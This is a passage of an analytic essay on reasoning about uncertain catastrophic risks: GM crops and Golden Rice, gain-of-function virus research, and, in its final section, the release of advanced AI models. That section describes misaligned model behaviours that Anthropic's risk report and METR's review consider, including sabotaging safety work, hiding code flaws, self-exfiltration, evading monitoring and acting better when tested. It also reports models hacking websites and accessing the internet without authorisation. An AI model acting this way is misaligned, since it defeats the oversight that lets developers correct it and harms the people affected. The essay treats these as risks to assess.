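The argument therefore depends on whether modified crops really carry a risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues would allow small amounts of nuclear power, because a reactor accident damages one region and people have studied the risks extensively. They treat modified crops differently because the plants can breed with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the two. Huge numbers of people also eat these crops. In 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were modified. Traditional breeders changed plants gradually, so a harmful variety would die out locally, whereas a company can put the same new gene into fields across the world within a few years.

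Genetically modified plants can escape from the fields where they are grown. In 2003, wind carried pollen and seed from an experimental weedkiller-resistant grass out of its trial fields in Oregon. Some of the pollen travelled 21 kilometres, and nobody has managed to eradicate the escaped grass. So far it has become a stubborn weed in irrigation ditches but has not caused an ecosystem to collapse. Resistance to a weedkiller gives a plant no advantage where nobody sprays that weedkiller, and many crops compete badly without a farmer's help.

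The contrast with traditional breeding is less convincing. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American corn crop because most of the hybrids farmers planted had inherited the same weakness. Breeders had created those hybrids without genetic engineering. Taleb and colleagues accept that planting a single variety everywhere is dangerous in itself, and cite the Irish potato famine as an example. This danger is a good reason to limit crop uniformity, whatever method produced the crops.

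*Genetically Engineered Crops* (US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2016) is the largest review of the evidence. A committee of 20 experts examined about 900 studies and compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten modified food for two decades, with rates in western Europe, where people had eaten very little. They found no sign that modified food had increased cancer, obesity, kidney disease, autism or food allergies. They also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental damage, although they warned that slow changes are hard to trace to a cause. Weeds had become resistant to the main weedkiller, which was a serious problem for farmers. The committee saw no evidence that modified crops had made average American yields grow faster, so the benefits were less impressive than some supporters claimed.

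Krimsky and Schwab (2017) reported in *PLOS ONE* that six of the 20 committee members had financial interests that the review had not disclosed, such as patents or research money from companies. This is a reason to check the review more carefully, but it does not identify a mistake in it. Hilbeck and colleagues had already objected in *No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (2015) that nobody had followed people who ate modified food and compared them with people who didn't. The committee's comparison of continents is a crude substitute for such a study and could easily miss a small rise in a common disease.

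The safety record of modified crops is better evidence against a very large harm than against a small one, and the ruin argument concerns very large harms. Taleb and colleagues would answer that when ruin is possible, the evidence arrives too late to be useful, so a clean record proves nothing. They are right that 20 safe years cannot exclude a one-in-10,000 danger. But they also need to show a plausible way that a modified soybean could end agriculture, and cross-breeding and uniform planting are not enough. Their argument fits some other inventions much better, such as gene drives. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a whole wild population from a small release.

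### Golden Rice and the children it was meant to help

Ordinary white rice contains no beta-carotene, the orange substance in carrots that the body turns into vitamin A. Children who live mostly on rice can therefore lack the vitamin, which makes them more likely to go blind or die of common infections. In 1999 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer made rice that produces beta-carotene in the grain. Rice plants already make it in their leaves, and two added genes switch the process back on in the grain. The developers planned to let poor farmers use the technology for free, but no country approved it for commercial growing until 2021.

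Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice. These are disability-adjusted life years, which count years lost to early death plus years of illness or blindness, weighted by severity.

They started from an estimate that vitamin A deficiency cost India 2.3 million such years annually and killed about 71,600 children. They then used a pessimistic forecast, in which Golden Rice would save only about 204,000 years annually, or 9% of the total. Adding up the benefits from 2002 onward, and discounting later ones by about 3% a year, they got 5.567 million years. A start in 2012 would push all the benefits back by a decade:

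loss from delay = 5.567 million × (1 − e^(−0.02955 × 10)) ≈ 1.42 million

Without discounting, the loss over the decade is 2.04 million.

Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how large a harm India's government must have feared for the delay to make sense. They assumed that officials had an even chance of learning that the fear was groundless, and would wait ten years on average to find out. Approving at once is then better unless the feared harm exceeds:

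net benefit × [r + (1 − q) × h] ÷ (r + h)

Here r is the discount rate (0.02955), q is the chance that the fear is groundless (0.5), and h is the yearly rate at which an answer arrives (0.1). With a net benefit of $2.76 billion, the threshold is about $1.7 billion, or 3.4 million healthy years at the $500 they assigned to each.

"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" treats $1.7 billion, the harm needed to justify India's ten-year wait for the new rice, as a measure of the opposition's power. The figure doesn't show that the fear was unreasonable. A failure of India's rice harvest would cost far more, so anyone who thought the new rice could cause one still had to ask how likely it was. The threshold is most useful for judging vaguer worries, because it shows how much harm they would have to involve to justify the delay.

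The number of lives saved is also uncertain. In 2013 Awasthi and colleagues reported a trial of vitamin A supplements among about a million young children in northern India. Deaths fell by about 4%, which could have been due to chance, whereas earlier trials had found reductions of roughly a quarter. If the 2013 result is accurate for India, better vitamin A intake would prevent far fewer deaths there than Wesseler and Zilberman assumed.

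### Who caused the delay

The year 2002 is the weakest part of the estimate. Golden Rice had barely left the laboratory then, and the first version contained only 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. A version with about 20 times as much followed in 2005, but the developers still had to breed the new genes into varieties that farmers would want. According to the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016), they were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary rice. In 2017, Indian breeders reported that crossing one leading version into a popular local variety had produced stunted plants with far lower yields, because the added DNA had interrupted a gene that controls growth.

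Greiner (2016), in *Don't Eat the Yellow Rice*, complained that the industry had promoted Golden Rice long before anyone had finished the technology or tested whether it worked in practice. *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*, in The Conversation, reports that Greenpeace had campaigned against Golden Rice for years but denied that its campaign was keeping the rice from farmers.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that they had taken the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced breeders, and that regulation had caused some of the technical problems. Regulators approve each gene insertion separately, and the expense led the developers to concentrate on one at a time. With looser rules, they could have tried many insertions at once and dropped any that stunted the plants. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify the 2002 date, because the improved version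 did not exist until 2005 and even good insertions would then have needed several years of breeding.

The estimate depends heavily on when farmers could first have planted a good variety. If they could have done so in 2005, the delay up to 2012 led to the loss of about 1.4 million healthy years of life, before discounting. If they could not have done so until 2012 or later, regulation and protest may have caused losses since then, but they caused none of the loss that Wesseler and Zilberman calculated.

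A newer estimate has similar problems. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) reports Abi Olvera's calculation that delay in 11 countries had killed about 106,000 children and blinded at least 210,000 more. She cites a World Health Organization estimate that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months. That estimate dates from the 1990s, and deaths have since fallen steeply, to about 17,000 worldwide in 2021 according to the Global Burden of Disease project. Olvera's total averages about 5,300 deaths a year over two decades, almost a third of the 2021 figure, which seems too many for a single food to have prevented in recent years. Even if the true number is a tenth of hers, the delay killed about 10,000 children, and no one has shown that the rice would have harmed anybody.

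### The Philippine courts

The recent delay to Golden Rice in the Philippines is easier to explain. The Philippine Rice Research Institute, the government body that developed the local version, lists safety approvals from Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States in 2018 and from Philippine regulators in 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow the rice commercially. In October 2022 the farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others asked the Supreme Court to stop its cultivation.

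The Philippine Court of Appeals ruled for the petitioners on 17 April 2024 and revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant (Pulta, *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, 2024). The judges relied on the precautionary principle, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, good or bad. They also ordered the government to strengthen its risk assessments and monitoring of genetically modified crops. The court amended its decision in August 2024 but kept the order against growing Golden Rice, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025, the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force (Manila Bulletin, *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo*, 2025).

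The judges' demand for better monitoring was reasonable, but no crop, including ordinary rice, could meet a standard of full certainty. The phrase comes from the Rio Declaration, where governments used it to say that uncertainty should not delay cost-effective protection. That principle applies only where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and uncertainty alone does not establish one. Meanwhile, Philippine farmers were growing modified corn on 741,000 hectares without the ecological disaster that the petitioners feared from rice.

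The ban also makes it harder to gather some of the evidence its supporters want. Greiner objected that nobody had run large trials to see whether the rice improves children's health in ordinary life. Such trials require farmers to grow the rice and families to eat it. A better order might have allowed planting in a few provinces, with regular blood tests for children and checks on neighbouring fields. If the crop did badly, farmers could have returned to their old seed, since rice mostly pollinates itself and spreads its genes less readily than corn.

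The ruling has not stopped every modified rice. PhilRice (2026) reports that regulators granted a permit on 27 April 2026 for a separate variety with extra iron and zinc. MASIPAG asked the government to suspend the permit. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that the network argued that the approval system still had the flaws the courts had exposed, and that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages. MASIPAG is probably right about the causes of malnutrition, but raising wages would take years, and children can eat fortified rice in the meantime.

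### Europe's rules for gene editing

Gene editing lets breeders make small, targeted changes to a plant's own DNA, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled, relying partly on the precautionary principle, that the strict rules for genetically modified organisms also covered edited plants. Lawmakers changed this with Regulation 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026 (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

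The law classifies edited plants by their DNA rather than by how breeders made them, an approach the National Academies had also favoured. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, regulators will treat a plant like a conventional one if its changes are limited in number and type and ordinary breeding could have produced them all. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and authorisation. So do plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, even if the changes are small.

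EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports that opponents said lawmakers had abolished "minimum rights" for consumers and breeders. Taleb and colleagues' argument suggests a different objection, that a change that could occur naturally in one plant differs from one that a company puts into millions of plants at once. But conventional seed companies do this too, and breeders have occasionally produced harmful plants without genetic engineering. In 1970 American growers withdrew the conventionally bred Lenape potato because it contained too much of a natural poison.

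The new rules will apply from 2028 and cover only plants. Edited farm animals and microorganisms remain under the old law, and Regnault-Roger and colleagues consider their exclusion a shortcoming. The extra caution is easier to defend, at least for microorganisms, because an escaped microbe can multiply and spread on its own.

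## Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

A few virologists have deliberately altered viruses in ways that might help them spread easily from person to person, the trait that makes an escaped microbe most dangerous. These researchers hope to learn which natural viruses are closest to causing a pandemic, while their critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding part of this work until it had assessed the risks and benefits. Governments have rarely come closer to delaying a risky technology until its risks were calculated.

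### The ferret experiments and the funding pause

The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu that seldom infects people but has killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. By late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had made related viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. After a public outcry, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. They later extended the halt, which lasted a year.

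In 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. government paused new funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. In its announcement, the U.S. Government (2014) called this "gain-of-function" research and acknowledged that it can help scientists judge which viruses might cause a pandemic. The pause would last until the government had a new policy for deciding what to fund. A formal assessment would inform that policy, but nobody had said how low the risk had to be.

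### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and offered an example of the calculation they wanted. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three numbers:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

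One estimate of the chance of infection comes from American reports on laboratories that handle especially dangerous germs and toxins. Between 2004 and 2010, workers in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-strictest of four levels, caught four infections. The reports covered the equivalent of 2,044 laboratories operating for one year, which gives a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. This is probably too low, because the 2,044 also includes laboratories at other levels. A second estimate comes from the records of one federal institute, where there were three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one a year for every 100 full-time workers.

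An infected worker may pass the virus to nobody, or to a few people before the outbreak dies out. One simulation gave a 10% to 20% chance of uncontrolled spread, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying the 5% to 60% range by a 0.2% chance of a worker infection per laboratory-year gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied those rates to a population of about seven billion. They assumed that the new virus would kill 1% to 60% of the people it infected, with the low figure for a virus much weaker than H5N1 and the high figure for one just as deadly. A pandemic would therefore kill 17 million to 1.6 billion people. After correcting an arithmetic mistake that had made the original article's figures too low, they estimated 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

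Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the death rate, which nobody can know for a virus that does not yet exist. Lipsitch and Inglesby also listed reasons why the whole range might be too high. For example, many of these laboratories had extra safeguards, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But the lower figure assumes the lowest value for every input, and 2,000 expected deaths a year is an enormous toll for one laboratory's research.

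### Fouchier's 33 billion years

In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident reports but reached a very different answer. He calculated that an infection would spread beyond a worker in his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Even if every such event caused a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people, a toll he considered unrealistic, the expected loss would be about 0.05 lives a year.

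His figure is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, and counting by worker | 14 | The same accident reports |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
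| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Studies of flu treatment |
| Less virus shed by staff who are infected anyway | 100 | Assumption, with some support from studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Assumed fall from 100 contacts to one or none |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Ferret experiments |

The first adjustment has two parts. None of the four infections involved a virus, so Fouchier put the number of viral infections at less than one, which lowered the rate fourfold. He then divided the rate by the average number of people with access to each laboratory, about 34, and multiplied it by the ten with access to his own, which lowered it by a further factor of 3.4.

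The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, together reduce the calculated risk 100,000-fold. Without them, Fouchier's estimate would be one escape in about 330,000 years.

### What each side got wrong

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to nearly every line. A record of no viral infections does not show that the rate is below one in 2,044. By the usual rule for events with no recorded cases, it could be as high as three in 2,044, or 0.15%, only slightly below the original 0.2%. The true limit is higher still, because only some of those laboratories worked with viruses. Workers in other countries had also caught viruses in high-security laboratories, and many infections go unreported.

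They added that the 0.2% rate already reflected vaccines and prompt treatment at many laboratories, so Fouchier had partly counted these benefits twice. Based on the clinical evidence, they thought drugs and a vaccine would make an infected worker five to eight times less contagious, not 100 times.

Their best objection is that drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. The simulation they had used put the chance of missing an infection at roughly 5% to 15%. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as usual, while Fouchier's two factors of 100 apply to the rest:

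remaining chance of spread = (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.1

A single failure then defeats both safeguards, just as one flood can disable two backup pumps at a nuclear plant. Together the safeguards reduce the risk about tenfold instead of 10,000-fold, so the figure of 33 billion years falls to 33 million.

Recent accidents suggested that such failures were realistic. In three incidents, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had moved dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated with bird flu. Fouchier correctly answered that none of these incidents had infected anyone, but they still show that people can bypass good equipment by mistake.

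The two sides also disagreed about whether results in ferrets apply to people. Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he now argued that it would probably spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this weakens the case for the research more than it reduces the danger. If only one ferret-adapted strain in four were dangerous to people, the risk would fall by just three-quarters, but health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

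### Klotz's figures

Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, took a different approach and accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, imagined 30 laboratories working for ten years, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an infection every year. The chance of at least one infection is:

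1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300 ≈ 0.0003

He assumed that an infection would have a 10% chance of starting a pandemic and that the pandemic would kill 140 million people. The result is 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory each year. He wrote that no review board would approve a study on human subjects with that many potential deaths.

The next table compares the estimates. The two higher Klotz rows apply his assumptions about spread and deaths to the other infection rates he considered.

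| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1.6 million |
| Klotz, infection rate from accident reports | 1 in 5,000 | 28,000 |
| Klotz, one-tenth of that rate | 1 in 50,000 | 2,800 |
| Klotz, Fouchier's infection rate | 1 in 10 million | 14 |
| Fouchier | less than 1 in 33 billion | less than 0.05 |

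Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, said that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, not 30. Using his count would lower the total but not the figure per laboratory. His objection to the 10% chance of spread matters much more, because replacing the 10% with his own figure of about one in 100,000 reduces the 14 deaths to 0.0014. He also called 140 million deaths far worse than any flu pandemic on record. That is true in absolute numbers, but 140 million deaths would be 2% of the world's population, and by a common estimate the 1918 flu killed nearly 3%.

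In the same reply, Fouchier conceded that his factor of 10 for better equipment and training needed more analysis, that no vaccine was readily available for some of the viruses in such studies, and that safety equipment can't stop someone from stealing a virus.

Klotz (2019) estimated a 5% to 40% chance that an escaped virus would start a pandemic, but admitted that nobody knew how well these viruses would spread among people. At best, he wrote, they would soon die out and cause little or no illness.

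### Missing data or an incalculable risk

When Lipsitch presented his estimate at a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier responded, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Fouchier published his own numbers a few weeks later. Rozell reviewed the exchange in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* in July 2015 and concluded that no calculation was likely to settle it. The two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence and, in part, about values. He noted, for example, that a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9% chance of one death have the same expected death toll, although few people would treat them alike.

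Rozell is right about the values, but most of the 40-million-fold gap came from assumptions that the available evidence did not support. Suppose we start from the 0.2% infection rate, accept Fouchier's factor of 10 for equipment and training, and assume that drugs and quarantine together reduce the chance of spread tenfold. The chance of a pandemic is then between one in a million and one in 80,000 per laboratory-year. This is about 100 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and 400,000 times higher than Fouchier's.

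That range is still very uncertain, and some of the uncertainty would be hard to remove. No one can ethically test how well a new virus spreads among people. Researchers also can't use accident records to confirm a rate as low as one infection in a million laboratory-years, because they would need about three million laboratory-years without an infection. But they could measure how often workers make particular mistakes or fail to notice an exposure, and combine the results as nuclear engineers do.

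Fouchier's figure is also so small that the chance that his reasoning is wrong matters more than the figure itself. If there were a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate was correct, the risk would be at least one in a million per laboratory-year, about 33,000 times his figure.

### The official assessment

NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to make the official assessment. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) divided the work into a numerical analysis of accidents, a partly numerical analysis of deliberate misuse, and a separate assessment of the benefits.

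The firm finished its risk assessment in April 2016. Two of its scientists, Ritterson and Casagrande, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) that NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but they could supply only relative risks. They could estimate how much riskier one experiment was than another, but not how often either would cause an accident. Officials can use relative risks to decide which experiments need the most protection, but not to decide whether the riskiest one is safe enough. An experiment ten times as risky as another may be acceptable if the other's risk is tiny, but not if it is large.

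Human error was the largest source of risk and the one with the least data. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. The team found only one source that had measured human error in biological work, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so it had to take most of its error rates from nuclear power and aviation. The United States also lacked a reliable count of its high-security laboratories.

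Ritterson and Casagrande thought the absolute risk could be calculated if the missing data were collected, which they said would take fairly simple research. They suggested spending $5 million a year on it, about a thousandth of one federal institute's budget. They also wanted a national system for reporting accidents and near misses without blame, like the one American aviation created after a 1974 crash killed 92 people. Another airline had narrowly escaped the same accident weeks earlier, but its warning had not reached the rest of the industry.

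The pause was a good opportunity to start collecting such data, but the government largely missed it, so waiting did less to inform later decisions than it could have.

### Why the pause ended

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended ending the pause once the government had a system for reviewing risky projects. The health department published one in December 2017. NIH lifted the pause the same day, after just over three years, with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

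According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the new system applied to viruses and other germs that were "likely" to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and "likely" to cause serious illness or death. Reviewers had to decide what "likely" meant. So the pause ended with safeguards in place but the risk still uncalculated, as the halt to recombinant DNA work had.

The scientists who wanted to resume were relieved. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that even some experts who welcomed the framework thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. NIH director Francis Collins played down the change. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that he pointed out NIH had kept assessing and funding some of these experiments during the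 pause.

### What the pauses cost

Supporters of the research say that pausing it weakens surveillance for new pandemics. CDC scientists reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding changes in local bird flu viruses that ferret experiments had linked to easier spread. They used similar warning signs to judge the threat from H7N9, another bird flu. Supporters also credit gain-of-function work with higher vaccine yields and better animal models of human disease. They fear that repeated pauses discourage young scientists from entering virology.

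The pause directly affected less research than this suggests. It exempted surveillance and vaccine development, and Lipsitch and Inglesby counted about 18 NIH projects that it might affect. They also doubted the value of the warning signs, because nobody had identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. The strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known signs, so officials who relied on that sign might have focused on other strains.

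Better warnings would save lives only if health systems could act on them. Rozell notes that a year after the 2009 pandemic began, there was enough vaccine for only a quarter of the world's population.

I know of no good estimate of the lives lost to the pause, but a rough calculation shows what would have to be true for it to do more harm than good. Fouchier observes that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. Suppose that the research would prevent 1% of the deaths in future pandemics, and that a three-year pause in ten laboratories delays this benefit by three years. If an accidental pandemic would be as deadly as a natural one, the break-even probability is:

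(0.01 × 3/30) ÷ 30 laboratory-years ≈ 1 in 30,000 per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby's whole range is above this line, which favours the pause. Fouchier's estimate is far below it, and Klotz's figures fall on both sides. The decision to pause depends on whose number is right, unlike the decision to close Germany's reactors. It also depends on the 1%, which is only a guess.

Critics would put the break-even probability much lower, because they compare the research with other uses of the same money. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply a principle from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments written after the Nazi doctors' trial. The principle allows scientists to risk lives only for a large enough benefit that they cannot get more safely. If safer flu research would prevent 0.9% of pandemic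 deaths for the same money, the dangerous work would prevent only another 0.1%, and the break-even probability would fall to one in 300,000.

Kawaoka, who supports the work, agreed at the December 2014 meeting that scientists could answer some questions with less dangerous viruses. Rozell recommends designing experiments to avoid the hazard instead of relying on equipment and rules to contain it. This also protects against a thief who ignores the safety rules, because the laboratory has no dangerous virus to steal.

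Safer methods can't replace every experiment. Supporters argue that only making a contagious form of H5N1 could prove that one was possible. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the experiments, and say they saw no effect on preparations afterwards. If the proof did not change what anyone did, it had little practical value. But Lipsitch did not want to ban all the paused work. He thought experiments to adapt SARS and MERS viruses to laboratory animals might be different, because animals that catch a disease are useful for testing treatments.

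### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

Suspicion that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, later made this research a much larger political issue. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and giving officials 120 days to replace the 2024 oversight rules. They took more than a year.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and came out on 28 July. It permanently bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, more contagious or more resistant to treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms. It does not cover purely computational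 research, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on an official list of concerns.

A project that only might have such an outcome can still get funding, but only after an independent panel concludes that the ban does not cover it. The panel should normally decide within 90 days, or within 30 in emergencies and urgent national security cases. Researchers must classify their own projects, and those who break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences research for up to five years.

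The policy requires scientists to compare risks and benefits for borderline projects, but it gives no numerical limit and no estimate of the risk from the work it bans. Its test is whether experts would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". The government, which earlier waited for a risk calculation, now bans work without one. Gardiner's narrow version of the precautionary principle would support banning experiments if scientists can get most of the benefits in safer ways. The ban is harder to justify for work that has no good substitute, which may include some work in broad categories such as changing which species a germ can infect.

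Much therefore depends on how the panel applies the definitions and how quickly officials correct them. The government must review the policy at least every four years, which should make it easier to revise than the recombinant DNA rules of 1976. The 2025 suspension also covers the borderline projects and will continue until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the review process.

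The ban covers only federally funded research. Universities that take federal money must also report similar work funded by other sources. Laboratories with no federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules, and according to the policy, stopping them from doing this research would take a new law.

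## Releasing advanced AI models whose risk is hard to measure

Companies that build advanced AI models now publish documents on whether those models could cause a catastrophe. Their main worry is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. At worst, people could permanently lose control of such a model. Virologists have records of laboratory infections, but nobody has records of a permanent loss of control over an AI model, so it is unclear how to calculate the risk with confidence.

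### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers, who included many leading AI researchers, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers to be confident that such systems would do good and that "their risks will be manageable". They wrote that this confidence "must be well justified and increase with the magnitude of a system's ...".

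The signers wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal juries apply that standard to evidence about past events, not to predictions of future harm. No leading developer paused, but if they had, six months might have passed without anyone learning enough to resume, because the signers set no acceptable probability of disaster and named no experiment that could provide the confidence they required.

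In October 2025 the institute organised a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This demand is stricter than the letter's because the ban has no time limit and developers do not judge their own work. But it covers less, since a company could release a model much more capable than GPT-4 without building a superintelligence.

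Scientific consensus is easier to check than a developer's confidence, because a survey can measure whether scientists agree. But scientists can agree and still be wrong, and a determined minority could delay a safe technology for years.

### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Companies have not waited for either condition. They argue in writing that the risk from their models is acceptable, and they sometimes let outsiders check the argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a detailed argument of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July.

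The company concentrated on eight ways in which a misaligned model could lead to disaster. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide flaws in computer code that would help later models, or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic then considered misalignment it already knew about, unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in unusual ones. For each, it reasoned as follows:

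expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

This resembles the calculations for nuclear accidents and escaped viruses, but Anthropic rates likelihood in words instead of numbers. It judged widespread unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and thought its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if that judgment was wrong. These words can cover a wide range of probabilities. If a disaster requires three steps that are each "unlikely", its probability is 1 in 8,000 if the word means 5%, but about 1 in 37 if it means 30%.

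Many of the ratings also depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models probably cannot plan or act against the company without leaving signs that its monitoring would catch. The lack of such signs is good evidence that the models are safe if this claim is true, but it means little otherwise. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document, points out that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would also fail if this one did.

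Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if the first claim is true and one in 100 if it is false, and that there is a 5% chance that it is false. The total risk is:

(0.95 × 1/10,000) + (0.05 × 1/100) ≈ 1 in 1,700

More than four-fifths of this risk comes from the 5% chance that the first claim is false, so more detail about the other claims would hardly change the total.

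Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. By his account, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, but the company found out only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. He also objects to the claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm from widespread unknown misalignment, because misalignment that stays unknown has already got past them. This seems right, and it means that Anthropic cannot treat the chance of missing a problem as independent of the chance of failing to prevent the harm.

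Anthropic made some allowance for mistakes of this kind. Its separate claims implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it was uncertain about those claims. Its previous rating was "very low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change. Raising the rating one step roughly follows the correction that Ord and colleagues recommended for collider risks, though nobody can say whether one step is enough.

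### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests what AI models can do, assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers thought the risk in July had probably been low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's training or safeguards.

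The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. A model may also behave better than usual when it identifies a situation as a likely test, which makes good results harder to interpret. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had raised this concern about an earlier model.

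Limited capability is a good reason to believe that a model is safe, because a model that can't do serious harm is safe whatever its aims are. The physicists at Los Alamos similarly argued that no atomic bomb could heat the air enough to ignite it, but they could calculate their margin of safety, and it was enormous. With AI models, the margin shrinks as capabilities grow, and nobody knows how large it was to begin with.

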